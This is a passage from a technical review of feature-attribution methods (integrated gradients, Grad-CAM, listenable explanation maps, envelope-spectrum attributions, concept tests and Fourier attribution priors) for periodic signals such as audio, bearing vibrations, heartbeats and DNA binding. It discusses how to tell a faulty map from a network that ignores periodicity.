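The result has better outside support than most attribution maps. Hulbert and colleagues cleaned the recordings from each station separately, yet the arrival times across stations roughly matched the speed of shear waves in the Earth. Over three months of 2018, they located 67,000 tremors near Vancouver Island, compared with 11,000 in an existing catalogue, although part of the increase comes from counting shorter events. The cleaned signals therefore probably contain real tremor. This doesn't show that the network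 relied on exactly those regions, because keeping only the loudest bursts, without using the network, might also preserve the arrival times. Their comparison with an ordinary band-pass filter only partly addresses this, since such a filter works the same way at every moment.

Xu and colleagues change IG's path instead of filtering its scores. Their method, Blur IG, starts from a completely blurred input, so there is no need to choose a baseline value. It gradually sharpens the input, multiplies the gradient by each pixel's change at every step, and adds up the products. Shifting the zero of the decibel scale doesn't affect the scores, because the difference between a pixel and its blurred version stays the same.

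Blur IG was applied to a network that labels a violin recording both "violin" and "music". For "violin", the scores summed to a positive total in the upper half of the spectrogram and a negative total in the lower half, in a ratio of about 19 to −1. For "music", the signs were reversed, with a ratio of about −33 to 1. The same pattern appeared when seven violin recordings were combined. High frequencies therefore support "violin" and count against "music", which a map of absolute values would hide.

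As the blur increased, the network's prediction changed from violin to synthesizer, singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the path is natural. They did not run a deletion test on audio, so the frequency ranges are only an illustration. The method may be more useful for harmonics than this example suggests. On the 100-hertz pitch with 40-millisecond windows, the lines are four rows apart, and a blur with a standard deviation of two rows removes more than 99% of the ripple between them. If scores build up only with less blur than this, that would suggest the network relies on the separate lines, not just the broad distribution of energy.

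### Coarse maps and fine maps

Grad-CAM, the best-known class activation map, works on a late convolutional layer. It weights the layer's feature maps by their average gradients for the class, adds them up, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the input. If the network has halved the spectrogram's resolution five times by that layer, each cell covers 32 rows of the spectrogram. At 25 hertz per row, a cell spans 800 hertz, or eight harmonics of a 100-hertz pitch, so the map can't show individual harmonics. Pixel-level gradients can, but their maps are often fragmented.

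*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) used attribution maps as masks on environmental sounds with added white noise, then ran the classifier on what was left.

| Method | Average mask value (1 = keep everything) | Same class predicted | Confidence rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 51% | 8.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 21% | 0.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 9% | 0% |

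Grad-CAM looks much more faithful, but its mask let through far more of the sound, so the comparison is unfair. Its maps also barely changed when Paissan and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, so they cannot depend much on what the network has learned.

Buck and colleagues compared the methods without fixing a mask size. They divided the spectrograms of 14 types of machine into five bands, each 1,600 hertz wide, and correlated each band's average relevance with the change in the network's anomaly score when they removed the band. The overall correlations were 0.884 for occlusion, 0.536 for Grad-CAM, 0.530 for IG and 0.400 for SmoothGrad. As they point out, occlusion has an advantage because the test is itself a form of occlusion. Grad-CAM's correlations varied widely, from −0.25 for a toy train to 0.92 for a toy car. The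 test also made all scores non-negative first, and a band that wide contains 16 harmonics of a 100-hertz pitch, so we can't use it to judge which method handles signs or harmonic lines best.

*Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) reports a similar disagreement. For abnormal sounds, occlusion and the network's own attention weights both highlighted a low-frequency band near the middle of the clip, while IG concentrated on single patches. For normal breathing, occlusion attributed most of the effect to frequencies that a filter had suppressed before the network received the recording. We can't determine from the map alone whether this is a real weakness of the network or a reaction to unnatural inputs.

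### Explanations made to be heard

Many people who understand sounds well cannot read a spectrogram. In *Diagrammatization*, Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) note that spectrograms may be irrelevant to doctors who listen to hearts. In their study, medical students preferred explanations drawn as standard heart murmur diagrams over saliency maps.

Another option is to play back the part of the recording that mattered. Parekh and colleagues first tried this by using an ordinary attribution map to filter a noisy recording of a rooster. The map was brightest at the right frequencies, but the filtered sound still contained a lot of noise. They blame the map's smoothness, which comes partly from enlarging a low-resolution layer. The network's mel-scale input added to the problem, because the mel scale merges frequencies into bands that get wider at higher frequencies.

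Their own method uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a spectrogram X as a product of two matrices without negative entries:

X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a spectral pattern, and the matching row of H gives its strength over time. A pattern can contain all the harmonics of a sound. If the dictionary W includes such a pattern, the lines at 100, 200 and 300 hertz can share a single score instead of appearing unconnected.

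The method has four steps:

1. Learn W from the training recordings. Parekh and colleagues used 100 patterns for a dataset of 50 kinds of environmental sound.
2. Train a second network, the interpreter, to compute H from the classifier's hidden layers. H has to reconstruct the recording and also allow a simple linear layer to imitate the classifier's output.
3. Score each pattern by its average strength times its weight in the linear layer, and keep the patterns above a threshold.
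4. Divide each bin among the patterns in proportion to their strength there, and turn the selected part back into sound with the phase of the original recording.

If two patterns contribute 3 and 1 to the same bin, for example, they get three quarters and one quarter of its value.

Removing the selected patterns lowered the median probability of the predicted class by 0.113 at the lowest threshold, compared with less than 0.0001 for the same number of random patterns. At the highest threshold, the drop was only 0.002. A more serious limitation is that the scores explain the interpreter's linear layer rather than the classifier, and the two had the same top class for only 65.7% of the environmental recordings.

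Paissan and colleagues removed the dictionary in their method, L-MAC. A decoder takes the classifier's hidden-layer outputs and produces a mask for the spectrogram. They train the decoder so that the classifier's predictions are confident on the part the mask keeps and uncertain on the rest, with a penalty for large masks. The mask applies to the full spectrogram, not the compressed version the classifier receives, so the result can be turned into sound. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends the approach to classifiers that match sounds with text descriptions.

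On the noisy recordings in the table above, L-MAC's average mask value was only 0.06, but the classifier predicted the same class from the selected part alone 86% of the time. Removing that part reduced the class score by 0.33, almost as much as removing the whole spectrogram (0.34). These results are strong, but the tests measure nearly what the decoder was trained to achieve. A more independent check was to delete the highlighted bins and train a new classifier on what remained. Its accuracy fell faster than after random deletions, so the masks find informative parts of the sound, but this doesn't show whether the original classifier used them.

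*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the artifacts from the borrowed phase by producing the waveform directly, with a network designed to separate sound sources. In a test with 19 listeners, the two versions that drew most on the classifier's hidden layers received better ratings than L-MAC.

### Whether a pleasant sound is a faithful one

Listeners can judge whether an explanation sounds like a dog, but not whether the classifier used that part of the recording. The listening tests by Parekh, Paissan and Mancini all asked how well the explanation matched the part of the sound associated with the given class, and Paissan and Mancini also asked about audio quality. An ideal sound separator would get top ratings without access to the classifier. Parekh and colleagues say that an understandable explanation need not be faithful.

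Paissan and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They fine-tuned L-MAC for better sound by making the masked spectrogram closer to the clean recording. The table compares the results with those of Listen to Interpret on mixtures of two sounds. The ratings come from 15 listeners and five of the mixtures.

| Version | Listener rating (0–100) | Same class predicted | Confidence rises |
|---|---|---|---|
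| L-MAC | 64.0 | 81% | 60.6% |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 66.7 | 70% | 37.6% |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned more selectively | 67.2 | 74% | 45.9% |
| Listen to Interpret | 50.8 | 35% | 5.0% |

Fine-tuning raised the ratings slightly and lowered both measures of faithfulness. The rating differences are small for so few listeners, but they don't justify using sound quality as a substitute for faithfulness. Listen to Interpret scored worst on every measure, so poor sound quality and low faithfulness can also occur together.

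One test of LMAC-TD raises doubts about faithfulness scores, because it shows that an explanation can score high without using anything the classifier computed for the recording being explained. LMAC-TD's mask depends on a weighted mix of the classifier's hidden layers and the encoded audio. Mancini and colleagues also tested a version with the weight of the hidden layers set to zero, so that the mask for a new recording came from the audio alone. The classifier still predicted the same class from 86% of the explanations, compared with 91% for the best version and 42% for L-MAC. The masks may well be right, since the classifier did shape this version during training.

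Tests with known answers can contradict scores based on masking. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) compared explanation methods on a network that counted bass-drum hits with 97% accuracy. A form of SHAP was the best method when judged by how far the output fell after masking the top-ranked segments, but the worst when judged by whether it ranked the actual hits highest. The known positions of the hits are an imperfect standard because each hit ends in a nearly silent tail that the network probably ignores, but cutting off the tails did not change the ranking of the methods.

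Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, planted a steady high-frequency noise in every recording of unhealthy chickens. They then tested four listenable explainers, including Listen to Interpret and LMAC-TD. Fidelity measures how much the classifier's confidence falls without the highlighted part. The reliability score is meant to detect shortcuts such as the planted noise:

1. Compute IG maps for four different networks and mark the top-scoring bins of each.
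2. Count the bins that the networks agree on.
3. Shift each network's marks by a random amount of time and count again.
4. Divide the shifted count by the original one and subtract the result from 1.

Brief events lose their agreement when the marks shift, so they score close to 1. Steady sounds keep it and score 0.

AudioLIME, which applies LIME to separated sound sources, had a fidelity of 0.92 and a reliability of 0.40. LMAC-TD scored similarly, at 0.91 and 0.43. CoughLIME, a version of LIME for coughs, had the highest reliability (0.67) but a fidelity of only 0.15. Madabushi and colleagues explain that it often missed the shortcut, highlighting brief events instead of the planted noise. The scores varied widely between recordings.

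Another problem is that the score for the same periodic sound can change with the window length. Suppose all four networks correctly rely on the 100-hertz pulses from the start of this section, perhaps because they indicate a faulty motor. With 40-millisecond windows, the marks form horizontal lines that no shift in time can change, so the reliability is 0. With 5-millisecond windows, the marks fill every second column. After random shifts, all four networks agree on an average of one column in 16 instead of one in two, so the reliability is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

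## Telling a faulty map from a network that ignores the periodicity

The lack of a periodic pattern in an attribution map of a heartbeat or a vibration is evidence against the map only if the network uses the periodicity of the data. People who distrust such maps often overlook this condition. Neither periodic data nor high accuracy guarantees it, because a network can classify a whole test set correctly from loudness, background noise or the average level of the signal.

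It is also unsafe to infer from a repeating map that a network uses the rhythm. For example, two small networks could receive the signal 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, which contains two heartbeats. One network is the peak detector from earlier, which responds only to the shape of each beat. The other multiplies each sample by the sample six places later, wrapping around at the end, and adds up the products. The sum measures how well the signal matches itself after one period.

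| | Peak detector | Rhythm detector |
|---|---|---|
| IG scores for each beat | 0, −1, 8, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 16, 1, 0, 0 |
| Output | 12 | 36 |
| Output if the second beat comes one sample late | 12 | 16 |

Both maps repeat with the beats and have their largest scores on the peaks, so they can't distinguish a faulty map from a network that ignores the periodicity. Frequency maps of an exactly periodic signal can't either. We can tell the two apart without a map by delaying one beat and checking whether the network's output changes.

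### Three faults and how to separate them

If an expert looks for a rhythm in a map and can't find it, the fault may lie in one of three places:

- The network ignores the rhythm, and the map correctly leaves it out.
- The attribution method gives scores that misrepresent what the network computes.
- The explanation domain hides the rhythm, although the scores are correct. The time map of the two-tone classifier has this problem.

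*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites Gilpin and colleagues for the point that an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from a limitation of the model or of the explanation method. For signals, it may also come from the domain in which the explanation is expressed, such as time or frequency.

| Faults to separate | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network or method | Change the rhythm but keep the shape of each event | If the output stays the same, the network did not need the rhythm. If it changes, suspect the method. |
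| Network or domain | Map the same network in coordinates that can show a rhythm, then alter whatever the new map highlights | If the rhythm appears and altering it changes the output, the old domain hid it. If another feature passes this test, the network may rely on that instead. |
| Method or domain | Keep the network and the method, and change only the coordinates | If a rhythm that the network is known to use appears, the domain was at fault. If it appears in no suitable domain, suspect the method. |

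Making a heartbeat irregular may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output could change because the input is unfamiliar. A useful control is to make an equally large change that preserves the rhythm, such as slightly weakening every second beat if the network should ignore beat strength. If the output doesn't change when the rhythm does, the network may still use rhythm, since it could use both rhythm and shape when either is enough.

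### Errors that come from the method

Tests with a known task can expose a faulty method. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, generated a tone that rises in frequency, like a machine speeding up. In one class they cut off its peaks and troughs, which adds harmonics. Two steady tones, present in both classes, served as distractors. The networks took spectra as input and reached 100% accuracy, but none of the three attribution methods marked only the distinguishing harmonics in each recording:

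- Grad-CAM ignored the steady tones and found the harmonics, but for uncut signals it also marked regions without any information about the class.
- LRP marked the steady tones in both classes.
- A version of LIME found the right frequency range, but it produced one broad map for the whole dataset instead of one per recording.

These look like faults in the methods, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the networks ignored the steady tones. The networks could have used them as a reference for loudness, for example. Mey and Neufeld also displayed the LRP scores on a logarithmic colour scale, which makes small scores prominent. Removing the steady tones and running the networks again would show whether the tones mattered.

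In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) used a network with only two inputs, so they could inspect its output everywhere. The output was nearly flat except at the boundary between the classes. Points deep inside one flat region should therefore get similar scores, but for some of them IG gave one input a large positive score and the other a large negative score. These scores nearly cancelled, so the map still satisfied completeness.

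Salek and Enguehard propose an additional rule that the absolute values of the scores should add up to the size of the change in output. This rule is too strict for oscillating signals because, together with completeness, it forces all scores to have the same sign. The two-tone map would fail it, even though its negative scores are correct.

### Impacts, ringing and the envelope

A bearing holds a rotating shaft on a ring of balls. If the outer ring has a crack, every ball that passes hits it, and each impact makes the machine ring briefly at several thousand hertz. The impacts repeat at a frequency that engineers can calculate:

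BPFO = (n/2) f (1 − (d/D) cos α)

BPFO stands for "ball passing frequency, outer ring". Here n is the number of balls, f is the shaft's rotation frequency, d is the diameter of a ball, D is the diameter of the bearing, and α is the contact angle. For a crack in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus. For a common test bearing turning 30 times per second, *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 107.55 hertz for the outer ring and 162.45 hertz for the inner ring.

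An ordinary spectrum shows the ringing more clearly than the impacts. Suppose a 3,000-hertz oscillation gets stronger and weaker 100 times per second:

x(t) = [1 + cos(2π · 100t)] cos(2π · 3000t)

The signal's spectrum has peaks at 2,900, 3,000 and 3,100 hertz and nothing at 100. The 100-hertz rhythm is in the envelope, the factor in square brackets, which describes how the strength of the ringing changes. To find the envelope, engineers use the Hilbert transform H, which delays every oscillation by a quarter of a cycle and so turns cos θ into sin θ. The magnitude of the complex number x + iH(x) is the envelope, and its angle is the phase of the ringing. The DFT of the envelope, called the envelope spectrum, has a peak at 100 hertz in this example, along with a component at zero hertz from the envelope's mean.

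Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, compute attribution maps over the envelope spectrum for networks that take raw vibrations as input:

1. Split each sample into envelope and phase, so that xₙ = Aₙ cos θₙ.
2. Compute the DFT of the envelope A.
3. Hold the phases θₙ fixed, and put a layer in front of the network that turns the envelope spectrum back into A and multiplies each Aₙ by cos θₙ.
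4. Apply an attribution method to the envelope frequencies.

Holding the phases fixed makes the new layer linear. With silence as the baseline, the IG scores therefore add up to the same total as the time map, as they do with an inverse DFT layer.

In the 3,000-hertz example, this map can separate the ringing from the rhythm of its pulses, but not completely. For an energy detector tuned to 3,000 hertz, the map assigns the whole score to the envelope's mean and none to 100 hertz. A network that sums the squares of all samples measures only loudness, and its output would be the same if the strength pulsed 90 times per second. Yet the map still assigns a third of that network's score to 100 hertz.

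### Three networks and an engineer's rule

Decker and colleagues measure how much of a map falls on the frequencies that an engineer would check. Let I be the set containing the fault frequency and its harmonics, and let φₖ be the score of envelope frequency k. The informative attribution share (IAS) and the informative signal-to-noise ratio (ISNR) are

IAS = Σ|φₖ| over I ÷ Σ|φₖ| over all k

ISNR = 10 log₁₀(Σφₖ² over I ÷ Σφₖ² outside I)

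Suppose the fault frequency and one harmonic score 2 and 1, and ten other frequencies score 0.3 each. The IAS is 0.5 and the ISNR is 7.4 decibels. If 100 other frequencies score 0.03 each instead, the IAS is still 0.5, but the ISNR rises to 17.4 decibels because it squares the scores, which reduces the influence of small ones. Both measures ignore the signs of the scores, so a network that treated the fault frequency as evidence against a fault could still appear well aligned.

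They trained three networks to distinguish healthy bearings from artificially damaged ones at 1,500 revolutions per minute, then tested them on bearings with real wear and at a new speed, 900 revolutions per minute. For comparison, they built a simple rule that detects a fault when the fault frequency and its harmonics contain enough of the envelope's energy. The table shows recall, the share of faults detected.

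| | Training data | Real faults | Real faults, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.581 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.993 | 0.814 | 0.524 |
| Fully connected network | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.462 |
| Envelope rule | 0.815 | 0.751 | 0.844 |

All three networks looked nearly perfect on the training data, but Decker and colleagues found the networks' time maps incomprehensible. For one real fault, the convolutional network's envelope map had a clear peak at the fault frequency, and the network detected the fault. The fully connected network missed the fault, and its envelope map had several peaks at unrelated frequencies. This suggests that the convolutional network's time map was hard to read mainly because it showed attributions over time rather than frequency.

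The alignment scores came from four attribution methods and up to ten harmonics, with a tolerance of 2%. On faults that the envelope rule could detect, the convolutional network was the most aligned, followed by the recurrent and then the fully connected network. The networks ranked in the same order by recall on real faults. All three were much less aligned on faults that the rule missed, so they probably detected those from other features. An engineer would want a network to catch faults that the standard method misses, so using other features need not be a flaw.

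Three networks are too few to establish that alignment predicts performance, because two unrelated rankings of three networks would match one time in six. The networks also differ in architecture, which could affect both alignment and recall. At the new speed, the two better-aligned networks kept a precision above 0.99, while the fully connected one had 0.487. But the two still missed more than 40% of the faults. The envelope rule found more faults than any network at that speed, though its precision was only 0.657 and Decker and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each dataset. A better test would be to train many networks of the same design and compare their alignment with their recall.

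Chen and colleagues isolate the effect of the domain more cleanly. They simulated three classes of vibration signal with known components, trained a network to 99.98% accuracy, and applied SHAP to it in several domains. The time-domain map marked some impacts but gave no useful insight. In the envelope domain, SHAP assigned zero attribution to a component shared by all classes and positive attribution to the class-specific one. It also counted the absence of fault components as evidence for a healthy machine, which IG with a zero baseline could not do.

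In real recordings of an outer-ring fault, the envelope map could not separate two resonances, near 2,870 and 3,400 hertz, because both pulsed at the fault frequency. Chen and colleagues' cyclic-spectral map, which has one axis for resonance frequency and another for pulse rate, showed a higher attribution for the higher resonance.

### Accurate networks that learned something else

Many bearing studies use recordings of the same physical bearings for training and testing. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, warn that a network can then memorise each bearing and its label instead of learning to recognise faults. They cite earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% with stricter splits. Those comparisons also reduced the variety of the training data, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained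 model fixed and changed only the test set. In a simulation where no classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings, logistic regression did so on bearings it had been trained on.

Of 18 papers examined from 2025, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not specify. High accuracy in such a paper is weak evidence that the network uses the fault frequency, and an attribution map that doesn't show that frequency may be correct.

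One of Chen and colleagues' maps may be an example. On real bearings, the main evidence for "healthy" was a steady component at 360 hertz. Vieira and colleagues point out that this dataset contains only one healthy bearing configuration, so the component could identify that set-up rather than healthy bearings in general.

Vielhaben and colleagues found a clearer case in a network that sorts single heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the time map highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp spike in the middle of a heartbeat, as a cardiologist would expect. The frequency map of the same beat assigned much of the relevance to k = 0, the mean of the signal. The mean had the highest relevance in 44.3% of test samples, which the paper wrongly calls a majority, and in an even larger share of normal beats. This is a surprising amount of weight for a feature that cardiologists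 don't use. An expert who checked only the time map would probably have approved of the network.

The mean may be informative because it can reflect the beat's duration, which is medically relevant. The dataset pads every beat to the same length, about 187 samples. If the padding is zero and the beat itself averages 0.3, the padded recording has a mean of 0.16 for a beat of 100 samples and 0.22 for one of 140. The network could therefore be using the mean to estimate duration. Adding a small constant to each recording would show whether the diagnosis depends on the mean, and changing only the amount of padding would test the link with duration.

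### A spacing that ordinary maps revealed

A map in the original coordinates sometimes reveals a periodicity. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network called BPNet to predict where four proteins bind to 1,000-base stretches of DNA. Bases, the letters of the DNA sequence, take the place of time points. They used DeepLIFT to score how much each base contributed to the predicted binding.

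The scores rose and fell regularly around the binding sites of one protein, Nanog. Avsec and colleagues averaged them over many sites, subtracted the slow trend and computed a Fourier spectrum, which gave a period of 10.5 ± 0.3 bases. The DNA helix turns once every 10 to 11 bases, so sites at this spacing lie on the same side of the molecule.

The period in the Nanog maps did not simply come from the input. If a network is shift-invariant, its map of an exactly periodic signal must repeat, but the average letter frequencies around Nanog sites were not periodic. The maps for the other three proteins at the same kinds of site also lacked the period, which makes an artifact of the architecture unlikely. BPNet has no pooling layers, which are a common source of false patterns. And a DNA letter is either present or absent, so the scores don't have the regular gaps that appear where a wave crosses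 zero.

Avsec and colleagues also checked the result against evidence other than the attribution map. Nanog sites in the genome tend to be multiples of about 10.5 bases apart, and the measured binding was stronger at these distances. Five networks trained on different parts of the data reproduced the spacing. The researchers then edited the DNA of living cells to destroy one Nanog site, which weakened the periodic binding around it, as BPNet had predicted. This supports the idea that the sites cooperate, though moving a site by half a turn of the DNA helix would have tested the spacing more directly.

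*InfluenceNet*, a later and more transparent network trained on the same kind of binding data, also recovers the 10.5-base period. *MEPP*, a later statistical method for analysing DNA patterns, similarly finds a period of about 10 bases in the distribution of sites for Sox2, a partner protein, around Nanog sites.

### Whether experts should grade the map

Researchers often judge maps by how well they match expert knowledge. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* describes a study in which SHAP and LIME scores agreed strongly with the features cardiologists use. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) bases its evaluation of electrocardiogram maps on guidelines. For vibration signals, *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that the highlighted bands match known fault frequencies "in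 favorable cases".

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It gives the example of a judge who relies on a prediction that someone will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would trust it.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes plausibility among the criteria for a good explanation because it helps people accept and interpret the result. An engineer who sees a peak at the outer-ring frequency knows which part to inspect, but can do little with a map of 16,000 coloured samples. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be understandable to be useful, but treats faithfulness as a separate requirement.

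The main objection is that an expert's knowledge does not depend on the network. As *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out, a faithful map of a network with an implausible strategy will look implausible and get a poor grade. By that standard, the heartbeat map that highlighted the spike would score higher than the one that exposed the mean. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since a plausible explanation can persuade people even when the model is wrong.

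Expert agreement seems a reasonable way to compare networks if the attribution method and domain stay fixed and have passed other tests. Decker and colleagues use it this way. It is a poor way to compare attribution methods, because someone could plot the envelope spectrum of a damaged bearing, present it as an attribution map and get an excellent alignment score without running any network.

### Concept tests for vibrations

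We can also look for expert knowledge inside a network without making a map. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, adapt a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV):

1. Simulate vibrations with impacts at the fault frequency, and others whose impact frequency is random.
2. Feed both groups to the trained network and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
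3. Train a linear classifier to separate the groups. The direction that points from the random group to the fault group represents the concept.
4. For real recordings of that fault, check whether moving the activations slightly in this direction raises the fault's score. The TCAV score is the share of recordings for which it does.

The two groups differ systematically only in their rhythm, so the test separates rhythm from ringing better than a frequency map does. But the test works only if a linear classifier can tell the groups apart. Of the five architectures that Decker and colleagues tested, only DenseNet and ResNet met this condition consistently. All five were highly accurate on one of the datasets, so a network can perform well without representing the fault rhythm in a way that a linear classifier can detect. A failed concept test therefore doesn't prove that a network ignores the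 rhythm.

On bearings with real wear, DenseNet had a TCAV score of about 80% for outer-ring faults and a much lower one for inner-ring faults. It correctly identified 89% of the outer-ring recordings but only 60% of the inner-ring ones. DenseNet may have learned the rhythm of outer-ring faults better, but comparing two faults in one network is weak evidence. The TCAV score also reflects only the direction of each effect, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

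On artificial damage, most scores for both networks were around or below 50%. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on other patterns there, even though their activations distinguished the fault rhythm from random ones. The researchers cut the recordings into short segments before splitting them into training and test sets, so both sets probably included the same bearings. The other patterns could therefore be the signatures of individual bearings that Vieira and colleagues warn about. Testing the networks on new bearings would help to find out.

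## Building known structure into training and architecture

Attribution maps and concept tests examine a network after training. If we already know that a signal has certain harmonics, or that its starting point is arbitrary, we can penalise the network during training when its maps don't match what we expect, or restrict what it can compute. Filtering the gradients of a trained network, as Muzellec and colleagues do, changes only the map. Penalties and restrictions change the network itself, so they can make its predictions better or worse, but better predictions don't prove that the maps are more faithful.

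### Adding the map to the training loss

Training normally adjusts a network's weights θ to minimise a prediction loss L. An attribution prior adds a penalty on the maps. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* gives the general form:

minimise L(θ) + λ Ω(Φ(θ))

Here Φ(θ) is the attribution maps of the training examples, Ω is a penalty that is large for unwanted maps, and λ sets its weight. The penalty only has to be differentiable. For images, the paper's penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth maps.

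Training has to recompute the maps at every step. With integrated gradients, each map takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The paper instead uses expected gradients with one random baseline per example, which adds only one gradient computation per step. One baseline is enough because the errors average out over many steps.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the penalty made the maps smoother and more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 0.93 to 0.85. Whether maps should be smooth depends on the data. The two-tone map 3, 2, −1, 2, 3, 2, −1, 2 correctly describes its classifier but has a smoothness penalty of 15, while a uniform map has a penalty of 0.

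### A Fourier prior for DNA

Proteins that bind to DNA recognise short patterns called motifs, about 6 to 20 bases long. A map of a binding network should therefore mark runs of several bases, and isolated spikes are probably noise. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, turned this expectation into a penalty:

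1. During training, compute an attribution map from the input gradients and smooth it slightly.
2. Take the DFT of the map and keep the magnitudes of the positive frequencies.
3. Divide by their sum, so that m̂ᵢ is the share of frequency i.
4. Compute the penalty Lₚ = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ m̂ᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 up to a limit T and wᵢ = 1/(1 + (i − T)ˢ) above it.

In a sequence of 1,000 bases, a pattern that repeats every seven bases completes about 143 cycles, so a seven-base limit puts T near 143. Tseng and colleagues set s to 0.2. The weight then drops to 0.5 just above T and to 0.28 a hundred steps higher. If half of a map's magnitude lies below T and half lies a hundred steps above it, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. The 10.5-base rhythm that Avsec and colleagues found around Nanog sites completes about 95 cycles, which is below T, so this prior would not penalize it.

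They tested the prior on four datasets. Three record where particular proteins bind, and one records which stretches of DNA are accessible in a leukemia cell line. For each dataset, they trained binary networks, which give a yes-or-no answer per sequence, and profile networks, which predict the measured signal at every base. The table shows results for the binary networks without and with the prior. Accuracy is the best of 30 random starts. The other columns measure how similar the maps of different networks are, and higher values mean more similar maps.

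| Dataset | Accuracy | Map similarity, different random starts | Map similarity, all data against 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 88.0% → 88.3% | 95.6 → 134.3 | 29.8 → 42.0 |
| GATA2 | 85.5% → 86.2% | 105.8 → 140.5 | 29.6 → 43.5 |
| Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 | 84.6% → 85.4% | 107.0 → 129.0 | 43.1 → 53.1 |
| Accessible DNA | 90.0% → 90.4% | 121.1 → 197.5 | 48.3 → 67.2 |

The accuracy gains were small, but the maps became more stable. In the profile networks, similarity between maps from different random starts rose by 6% to 22%. Part of this increase could be automatic, since a penalty that pushes all maps towards slow variation makes them more alike even if they are wrong.

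The results on motifs are better evidence. Tseng and colleagues ran a motif-finding program on the maps of the profile networks for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2. It found two known Nanog motifs with the prior and neither without it. The share of attribution inside binding sites identified by a separate, more precise experiment rose from 0.69 to 0.79. On simulated sequences, where the motif positions were known, the share inside motifs rose from 0.22 to 0.66. They also measured these results with DeepSHAP, an attribution method that the training penalty did not use. The clearest exception was the binary network for accessible DNA, whose ranking of bases matched independently measured binding sites slightly less well with the prior (0.229 against 0.235).

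The Fourier prior is mainly a way to get better maps, since L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, improved prediction more. The maps from L2 regularisation matched the binding regions less well (0.585) than those from a network without any regularisation (0.595), while the prior's maps scored 0.616. In the reviews NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer asked for a plainer statement that the prior predicts worse than traditional regularisation.

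### The same penalty on a 200-hertz tone

The expectation behind the Fourier prior can be wrong for sound. Suppose we apply the prior to one-second recordings and set T to 100 cycles, assuming that no meaningful event is shorter than 10 milliseconds. The energy detector's maps for a 200-hertz tone are correct, but the prior still penalizes them. The gradient lies entirely at 200 cycles, so its penalty is 0.72. Gradient times input oscillates at 400 cycles and gets a penalty of 0.76.

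The penalty depends only on the scores' relative sizes, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't reduce it. The network has to change the shape of its map, for example by also responding to slow drift in the recording. That drift may have nothing to do with pitch, so the penalty could lead the network to learn a new shortcut.

One NeurIPS reviewer describes a related problem in DNA. A base in a motif can correctly receive a negative score between positive ones if replacing it with the ideal base would strengthen the prediction. The heartbeat peak detector's scores (0, −1, 8, −1, 0, 0) also switch between negative and positive. Another reviewer expects trouble with motifs shorter than the limit, which occur in proteins that bind to RNA.

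If we know a signal's fundamental, we could penalise everything except its harmonics. Let φₖ be the score of frequency k, computed through an inverse DFT layer, and let I be the set of known harmonics:

Ω = 1 − (Σ|φₖ| over I) ÷ (Σ|φₖ| over all k)

For the two-tone classifier, the scores are 16 and −4. If I contains only the first tone, the penalty is 4/20 = 0.2. Reducing the penalty to zero would mean removing the detector for the second tone, even though that tone is valid evidence against the class.

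This penalty also can't train a network to use rhythm. The peak detector, which doesn't use the rhythm, already has a penalty of zero on an exactly periodic heartbeat train. The penalty can only discourage the use of other frequencies, and only in recordings that contain them. Because Ω is one minus the informative attribution share, that share would also no longer be a fair test of a network trained with the penalty.

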